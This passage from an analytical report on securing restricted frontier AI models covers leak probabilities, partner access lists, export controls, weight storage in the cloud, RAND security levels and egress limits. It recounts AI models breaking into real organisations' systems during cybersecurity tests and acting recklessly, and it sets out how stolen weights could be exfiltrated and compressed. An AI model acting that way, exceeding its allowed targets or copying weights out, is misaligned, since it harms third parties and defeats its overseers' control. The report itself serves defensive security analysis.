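If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for 40 people, 63% for 1,000 and 86% for 2,000. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance per person. Lindner's "thousands" is also an outsider's guess, not a count from Anthropic.

When p is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p. A partner that cuts its testers from 100 to 10 therefore reduces the risk about as much as one that makes each of its 100 testers ten times less likely to leak, and cutting the number of testers is probably much easier. For the chance of a leak among 2,000 people to fall to 10%, p would have to be about 1 in 19,000.

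The formula also needs a time period. If 0.1% is each person's risk per month, a leak is almost certain when 1,000 people keep their access for a year.

In practice, leaks are not independent, because colleagues share login systems, gateways and administrators, so one mistake can expose everybody's access at once. Suppose the 2,000 people are split evenly among 40 companies, and access leaks only through company-wide mistakes, which each company has a 0.1% chance of making. Each person's access still has a 0.1% chance of being exposed, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 86% with independent leaks to about 4%. Each leak, however, would expose 50 people's access. Company-wide mistakes are probably more common than this. If each company had a 2% chance of making one, the chance of at least one leak would be 55%.

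The simple formula is also too optimistic because attackers don't pick people at random. If one person refuses a bribe or spots a fake login page, attackers can try the next, so the average person's carefulness matters less than that of the least careful person they can find.

The formula also treats all leaks alike, although a tester who lets a friend try the model does much less harm than one who sells access to a foreign intelligence service. The value of n has to include everyone who can reach the model. In the April case, access reportedly came through a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models, and a count of partners might leave out such a person.

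### How many organisations had Mythos?

Published figures for Project Glasswing range from about 40 to about 200. Most of the differences come from counting different things.

| Figure | Date | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 | April 2026 | Organisations beyond the named partners, though press reports often gave it as the total |
| Roughly 50 | April 2026 | All the initial partners |
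| About 150 | 2 June | Organisations added in the expansion |
| About 200 | 2 June | Initial and new partners together |
| 111, then about 50 more | Before 12 June | Organisations whose access Anthropic reported to the US government |
| More than 100 | 26 June | US organisations cleared to use Mythos 5 again |

The April figures are consistent, since eleven named outside partners and a little over 40 others make roughly 50. For June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gives the total as about 200 and reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants.

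No public document shows how the list of 111 organisations relates to the June expansion or the original partners. The list comes from a Washington Post report, which The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays. According to that report, the government approved the 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had given access to about 50 more. The total, about 161, is close to the 150 organisations in the June expansion, so the two lists may describe that expansion in two batches. But the Post's report concerns Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic announced the expansion for Mythos Preview. If the lists were meant to include the original partners too, they are about 40 organisations short.

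Anthropic chose the new partners mainly for how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. This is a sensible way to decide who needs the model, but not who can keep it secure. A water company, for example, may run critical systems with a small security team. Anthropic's security requirements for new partners may deal with this, but its announcement doesn't list them.

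In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. No developer can realistically prevent every leak among that many users. Even if only 1 user in 20,000 leaked access, the chance of at least one leak among 100,000 users would be 99%. A developer that offers access at this scale has to limit what a leaked account can do and how long it works.

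### The dispute over SK Telecom

The June expansion also led to a disagreement about who gets to approve a partner. The new organisations included SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China. Anthropic complied immediately. SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts" and that it had no ties to China.

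The denial is too sweeping, but the ties Tom's Hardware found are small. SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It set up a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2004 and still lists an investment of roughly $17 million in the venture. It sold its stake of about 6.6% in China Unicom itself in 2009.

Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large semiconductor and energy interests in China. That doesn't explain why officials singled out SK Telecom, because SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received access in the same expansion and the reports mention no demand to remove it. US officials may have had classified information about SK Telecom. None of the published accounts alleges that the company misused Mythos or passed it to anybody.

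It is unclear how much this dispute contributed to the export controls that followed. According to the Washington Post, officials began reviewing export controls because Anthropic took several days to name the additional 50 or so organisations, and then found the Korean carrier on the list. Wired's account, quoted at length in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, gives more weight to Amazon's later report to the White House that its researchers had got around some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The government's formal demand did not mention SK Telecom.

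Both versions come from anonymous sources, but in both, the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic's ability to control access. Anthropic could probably have avoided part of the problem by giving the government every name before granting access.

The developer had approved SK Telecom's use of Mythos, so it was not unauthorised access in the usual sense, and no password rule or entitlement check would have flagged it. The only safeguard against a badly chosen partner is the selection process, and here the developer and the government disagreed about the choice.

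### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had placed both models under export controls.

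Anthropic disabled both models for everybody. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable 5 in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the demonstration found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

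Five US senators wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that the shutdown was total because Anthropic had to comply at once and could not reliably check each user's nationality as requests arrived. An ordinary account has an email address, a payment method and perhaps a company name, none of which establishes nationality. The network address gives only a rough location, which a proxy can disguise, and even an accurate location would not distinguish a French engineer in Seattle from an American colleague at the next desk.

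Anthropic already asked some users for photo ID, but an ordinary driving licence doesn't show citizenship. Collecting passports from every user would have taken a long time and created a serious privacy problem. Business customers' users were no easier to check, because Anthropic may see only the company's account, and on Amazon Bedrock it can't see the requests at all by default.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. His letter granting this access, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, named the organisations in an annex. The State of AI, a news site, reports that these organisations no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, and that the exemption also covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. *US allows partial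 release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the group contained more than 100 US companies and institutions.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms the next day, with the cloud providers to follow. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

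The episode shows that a developer can quickly withdraw access by organisation or by model, but may be unable to do so by nationality. Anthropic removed SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked. It also switched off two models within hours and left its others running, and some early testers kept Mythos Preview throughout. It could do this because every request includes an account and a model name. It could not separate users by nationality, which its records didn't include.

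The partial return avoided this problem because the government dropped the nationality test and settled for a list of organisations, which Anthropic was able to enforce. A foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted one could not.

A developer can prepare to withdraw access selectively by collecting the relevant facts about users before it grants access. This is impractical for a public model, but with 200 approved organisations, Anthropic could require each one to register the people who will use the model, along with their employer and nationality. It could then remove one group while the rest kept their access. Every partner lost access to Mythos 5, which suggests that Anthropic either had no such records or could not act on them quickly enough. It may also have judged that a total shutdown was the only legally safe response to an order with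 no grace period.

A shutdown this broad hurts the defenders the restricted release was meant to help and makes customers abroad look for alternatives. The Asia Business Daily, citing Japan's Nikkei, reports that the Japanese government, which had planned to use the models for cyber defence, began talking more with OpenAI and Google. The senators worried that companies would turn to Chinese models because nobody could switch those off at short notice.

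### OpenAI's vetted access for cyber defenders

OpenAI lets security professionals apply for access, whereas Anthropic invited organisations into Glasswing. OpenAI announced a pilot in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and by 14 April it was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on identity checks and objective criteria, and to automate more of the process over time.

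With thousands of users, leaks are likely, so it matters what each account can do. In August OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces the filtering on ordinary models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much Blue and Red access differ. OpenAI tested how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. For the most dangerous requests in this test, a stolen Blue account would therefore have helped an attacker little more than an ordinary one, and a stolen Red account far more. But the test measured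 only whether the models complied with these requests, and a patient attacker might still get substantial help from a Blue account by breaking an attack into harmless-looking steps.

OpenAI also limits who can use the access inside an approved organisation. According to an OpenAI help page, approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, each user then has to switch it on. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval, so a Red customer doesn't get it automatically.

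Other rules make credentials harder to steal or reuse. OpenAI requires individual members to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a thief can't get in with only a password. It gave existing members until 1 October to comply. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from network addresses the customer has registered, so an API key copied from public code shouldn't work from the thief's own computer. Neither rule would do much to stop an approved person who runs prompts for a friend, or an intruder already inside the customer's network.

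OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or build it into products for their own customers, but makes an exception for approved security companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner programme in which companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can integrate OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products. Each partner then has to decide which of its customers can use them.

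Cloud platforms create a similar gap. In April OpenAI warned that it might restrict access through third-party platforms, where it knows less about who is making requests and why. It still offers GPT-5.6-Cyber on Amazon Bedrock, where by default Amazon does not share traffic with OpenAI, even if that traffic has been flagged.

OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". There are no known public figures on how many members have shared, lost or abused their access, so it's hard to say whether these problems are more common on OpenAI's long, tiered list or Anthropic's shorter one.

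### When a vendor's test environment fails

Developers also have to supervise the firms that test their models. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the testing partner as Irregular. The incidents show that a developer may know little about a vendor's environment, although no outsider used a model without permission.

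The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the connection.

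In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found these cases. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The review also missed some runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in another environment built by the same partner. So the fault, or one like it, had gone undetected for about six months.

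Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures. It later concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and acted recklessly. Even so, it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

One vendor's mistakes can affect several developers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three companies involved one testing firm. This is another case where leaks and failures aren't independent. Anthropic has never named the vendor involved in the Discord group's access in April, and nothing published links Irregular to that access.

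Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the model weights and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. But Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that this work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

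Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with a set of practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment.
- Somebody verifies this configuration before every evaluation. The partner also has the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and checks that the exercise is solvable.
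- Each prompt states which targets and actions the model may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, alerts a person if a run goes out of bounds, and ends the exercise.

An isolated network would have kept the models off the internet even if the prompts were badly written. Live monitoring could have ended the runs within minutes or hours, instead of leaving them for a review months later.

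The published practices would do less against an intruder like the Discord group. Keeping API keys outside the test environment makes them harder to copy, but the practices don't require a check that each contractor can call only the models assigned to them, which seems to be the check that failed in April. A monitor that looks for models leaving their test environment might also miss a person using a vendor's login to build a website.

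The practices also work only if vendors follow them. Anthropic promised in July to do more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, but the August announcement doesn't explain how it will check their compliance. Checking matters because the original failure was a misunderstanding about what the other company had done. Requiring someone to verify the network settings helps only if both companies know whose job it is. The developer should probably test the connection itself.

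The rules for testers did not yet cover organisations that use Mythos 5 for defence, although they also use the model without cyber safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it was developing companion practices for these partners.

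## Model weights on partners' infrastructure: copies, leaks and security levels

The cloud companies that run a restricted model receive its weights, while the organisations on Anthropic's and OpenAI's access lists can only use the model. Anthropic could remove SK Telecom from its access list as soon as the White House asked, but no developer can recall weights that somebody has copied out of a cloud company's data centre.

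### From one file to hundreds of copies

Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer of harrier-4, sells the model through a cloud company. The model's weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, so the file takes up a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Northgate encrypts the file and sends it to the cloud company, which stores a copy in each region where it will offer the model.

When the service starts, each server fetches the weights from storage, decrypts them and splits them among its accelerators. A chip with 141 gigabytes of memory can hold about a seventh of harrier-4, so a server with eight chips can hold the whole model, with a little memory left for computation. If the cloud company runs 50 such servers in each of ten regions, it has 500 complete copies in working memory and another ten in storage. These numbers are illustrative, since developers rarely publish the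 size of closed models, but the number of copies grows with demand whatever the model's size.

Encryption protects the file in transit and in storage. But the chips have to compute with the decrypted weights, so on an ordinary server, anyone who could read the memory of all eight chips would have the model. A single chip's memory contains only a fragment. Confidential computing is an attempt to prevent such access by isolating data from the machine's operator.

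On Bedrock, Amazon's staff own the accounts that hold each developer's model, and the developer cannot enter them. AWS's copy of the model includes the developer's training software as well as the software that answers requests. AWS describes this arrangement to reassure customers that companies like Anthropic can't read their prompts, but it says much less about how many people at Amazon could read the weights.

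Since Anthropic can't see Bedrock's logs, it would also depend on Amazon to notice if someone there copied Claude's weights, and to say so.

A developer can reduce the number of copies by offering a model in fewer regions. AWS offered Claude Mythos Preview only in Northern Virginia, which suggests that its weights were in far fewer places than those of an ordinary Claude model.

Google and Microsoft also hold copies of the models they run, but Anthropic itself operates the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft therefore doesn't need to handle Claude's weights as a file, though it still controls the machines and the building when the service runs on Azure.

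### What has leaked so far

In the two best-known leaks of restricted weights, the developer had deliberately shared the weights, and a recipient or someone close to a recipient passed them on.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that users download from one another's computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

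The second leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and users noticed that it behaved like models from the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model of the company's. The file was a compressed version with a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. Mensch took the leak lightly and suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

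Mistral lost only an old model, whereas the LLaMA weights were Meta's newest and most capable. Both companies also published other models openly. The leaks are still good evidence that a developer who sends weights to outside researchers or customers relies on every recipient to protect them. Anthropic relies on everyone with a Mythos login in much the same way, but a developer can't revoke a leaked file as it could a login. Today's restricted releases mostly avoid this problem by giving partners an endpoint and leaving the weights with a few cloud companies.

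Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became public within days, so a theft by someone who wanted to share the weights would probably have been noticed. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against theft by a government that wants a model for its own use, because the government would keep quiet and a developer or cloud company that discovered the theft might do the same.

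### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
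| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

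RAND says defences at SL1 to SL4 should probably stop the attacker each level is meant to stop, but those at SL5 only "could plausibly" do so. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the SL5 attacker as having expertise years ahead of anything public and access built up over decades. They want AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

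The scale applies to every place that holds a copy of the weights. If Northgate protected its own storage to SL4 but its cloud partner's data centres only reached SL3, an attacker would target the cloud partner, and harrier-4 would in effect have SL3 protection.

### Could Anthropic keep its promise on other companies' machines?

In 2025 this problem led to a public argument about Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2025), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The RSP required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. These models had to be "highly protected" against most attackers who tried to steal the weights.

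Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

In May 2025 Anthropic added another exclusion, for "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Other insiders remained in scope.

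Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argues as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, which must include any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. These companies run Claude in many ordinary data centres, without the extra precautions of a high-security government cloud.
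3. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights. It could alter the access logs, for example, or redirect a new copy to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that kind of access could extract the weights.

Habryka didn't consider Anthropic reckless for using these clouds. The complaint was that it had promised something it wasn't doing.

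Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. Habryka reports that Clinton later pointed to ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders as the answer to the post. If cloud executives count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could apply ASL-3 everywhere without promising any protection against them.

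Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took the same position and said Habryka's scenario was out of scope, so most of the argument that followed was about what "insider" meant.

#### Who is an insider?

Habryka thought the word plainly meant people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors too. On that reading, the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people. Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it also included everyone at the cloud companies with access to machines that process weights.

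Karnofsky thought it natural to read "insider" broadly, since people with authorised access cause similar security problems whoever employs them. The US government's cybersecurity agency uses the word in roughly this sense. Karnofsky also doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that more people had it inside Anthropic than outside.

That answer raised a new problem, because a data-centre manager might be able to reach a machine without being authorised to handle the weights on it. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to weights, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process weights. Habryka replied that, in that case, the managers didn't count as sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic had promised to stop them after all. Karnofsky guessed that people in this position would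 find it hard to get the weights out, but wasn't confident.

Either the exclusion covered many people at companies that compete with Anthropic, or Anthropic's promise depended on how well those companies secured their machines against their own staff.

Habryka's reading fits the text better. In explaining the May change, Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model, which suggests that it was thinking of its own staff. The same policy dealt with partners separately, by requiring Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

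#### Can a cloud company keep out its own staff?

A commenter on the post disputed its claims about physical access, arguing that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to what is on it. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers, so that no employee, even one with the highest privileges, can access a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

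Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often managed to break into it, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to do to prevent this. Most of those measures weren't yet standard practice. Habryka read the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not fully meet its recommendations, though a company can also publish recommendations that its suppliers already follow.

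Nitro is good evidence against a rogue technician, and much weaker evidence against the attacker Habryka described. The commenter was defending systems built to stop individual operators from getting around the controls. In Habryka's scenario the company itself wants the weights, and the company designs the hardware, writes the software and decides who may update it. Bedrock adds a further complication, because Amazon's own team owns the accounts that hold the models. A barrier between Amazon's staff and its customers doesn't necessarily stand between that team and the weights. (The commenter also recommended a paper on Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock, which may be more relevant here.)

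#### Would a cloud company try it?

Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve stealing from them while AI was anywhere near its current abilities. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka that such a theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain.

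Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, from which he thought the company had less to gain.

He also described a case in which theft might be profitable. Suppose 30% of a company's value depends on having the best AI model, and stealing a rival's weights would raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (30% × 10%). If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft is worthwhile for shareholders as long as getting caught would cost less than 30% of the company's value.

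This is a reasonable way to think about a company, but executives make the decisions, and they would personally risk prison. Amazon and Google had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so they would have damaged their own investment.

A foreign intelligence service that recruits or plants someone at a cloud company seems a more realistic threat. It doesn't need an executive's approval, and a fall in Amazon's share price wouldn't deter it. Anthropic's policy excluded insiders working for a state, so even the strictest reading of ASL-3 didn't promise protection against them.

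Anthropic said it left these attackers out because it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting help with weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft. Karnofsky similarly said that he was mostly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that a theft by Google would add little to that risk. This is persuasive if the thief keeps the weights private, but if the weights leak further, as LLaMA's did, the people Anthropic was worried about could get them too.

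The thread also includes an argument against strong security. If rivals could steal a model, companies might hesitate to spend $100 billion on training one, which would slow the race between them. Outsiders could also inspect stolen weights to see whether a secret model was dangerous. Habryka wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world. But outsiders can inspect a model without having its weights if the developer agrees to outside testing, and a thief who inspects the weights can also remove the model's refusals.

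### What Anthropic promises now

Habryka suggested that Anthropic either explicitly exempt the major cloud companies, choose a different word for the people it wanted to exclude, or define "insider". Karnofsky said that he would push for a clarification in the next version and that the policy probably contained too much specific detail.

Anthropic replaced the policy three months later, in February 2026, and dropped the detailed requirements for future models because it had found such lists too rigid. The new version therefore did not settle who counts as an insider. Anthropic hasn't said whether the dispute influenced the rewrite.

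The larger change was in what Anthropic promised to do alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, since a careful company that stops may fall behind less careful ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise them.

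Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
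| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research into unusually strong security, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and safeguards against insiders with the highest level of access |

SL4, the security level that should stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, appears only among the recommendations in the right-hand column. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations unilaterally, but it has promised to meet them if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

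In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will reach the last of these thresholds as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027, so the threshold could come first. Anthropic describes this as a goal rather than a commitment, and doesn't claim that meeting it would amount to SL4.

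The July policy has no rule specifically for cloud partners' staff or data centres. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Such a review could lead to strict terms for Amazon or Google, but the contracts aren't public.

Many of Anthropic's known controls also work only on systems it runs. Anthropic (2026) still lists plans from October 2024 to give employees temporary access to the weights only after they give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait. These are sensible defences, but Anthropic can't grant or refuse an Amazon employee access to an account that Amazon owns, so Amazon would have to run similar controls itself.

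In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the systems that run on them, because it was building its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines, which come without a cloud company's software. Running more of its own infrastructure gives Anthropic more control over who can reach the weights, but also makes it responsible for guarding buildings, which Amazon and Google have done for much longer.

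Anthropic has also tried working under much stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* records that in May the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. But the prototypes mainly tested how much isolation would reduce productivity, and the company postponed the matching physical security. A second project, which checks that answers come from a particular set of weights, could reveal that an intruder had altered a model but not that somebody had copied one.

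### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ties its security more directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection comparable to SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopts these protections depends partly on what other companies do.

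The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for models with "High" capability, including security controls against theft. It described these controls in general terms, such as limits on access, monitoring and audits.

Neither document appears to set separate rules for an outside host's staff. This gap matters less for Google, which runs Gemini mostly in its own data centres, where the people who could reach the machines are largely its own employees. The exceptions are the copies it puts in customers' buildings or supplies through companies such as Cirrascale. OpenAI is more exposed, because Microsoft and Amazon hold copies of its models and Los Alamos has o3 on its own supercomputer.

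### How much the written promises are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Protection of weights falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54% overall.

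The scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company could protect its weights well and still score badly for saying little about how. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. But Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that phrases such as "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The dispute over insiders illustrates how unclear the wording can be, since Anthropic had the most detailed framework by this measure and two informed readers still disagreed about whom it covered.

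Better wording wouldn't give a company the means to stop a determined state. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would do most for AI security. The resulting ranking put a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, ahead of every technical measure. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations, but only governments can provide a national deterrence strategy.

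## Technical barriers to copying weights from shared or rented hardware

A developer can make its weights harder to copy from machines that other companies own, though it can't deter a foreign state by itself. For example, it can limit how fast data leaves a building, or keep the weights encrypted until the hardware proves what software it is running. These barriers protect only the weights, so someone with a valid login could misuse the endpoint as easily as before.

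### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It can help protect a model's weights because they are far larger than its answers. The weights of Northgate's imaginary harrier-4, for example, take up a terabyte.

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could send out a 1-terabyte file of model weights in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, it would take about nine days, which gives a security team time to notice the theft. The slower connection can still carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes a token, so customers might never notice the limit.

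In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems. Its security systems can block outbound traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. There are no known public figures for the limits. Jason Clinton has stated that ASL-3 protections also apply in partners' clouds, which suggests that Amazon and Google have some version of the controls, but it is unclear how strict those are.

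A limit on outgoing data has to cover the whole service as well as each server. If Northgate's cloud partner ran 500 servers and allowed each to send 10 megabits a second, an intruder who controlled them all could copy the complete model in 27 minutes by sending a different piece from each. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar theft, spread over 10,000 servers, as too fast for people to stop.

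But a limit for the whole service can't be very low, because all the customers' answers have to fit under it. If each of the 500 servers writes 10,000 tokens a second, together they send out 20 million bytes of text a second, which adds up to the size of the model in about 14 hours. Models that return images, speech or video need even higher limits.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could also compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before copying them, which would cut the nine days to about 2 to 14 hours. They demonstrated the lower factor on a small model, while the higher one is a projection for much larger models.

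And an egress limit does nothing about an employee who walks out with the weights on a portable drive.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

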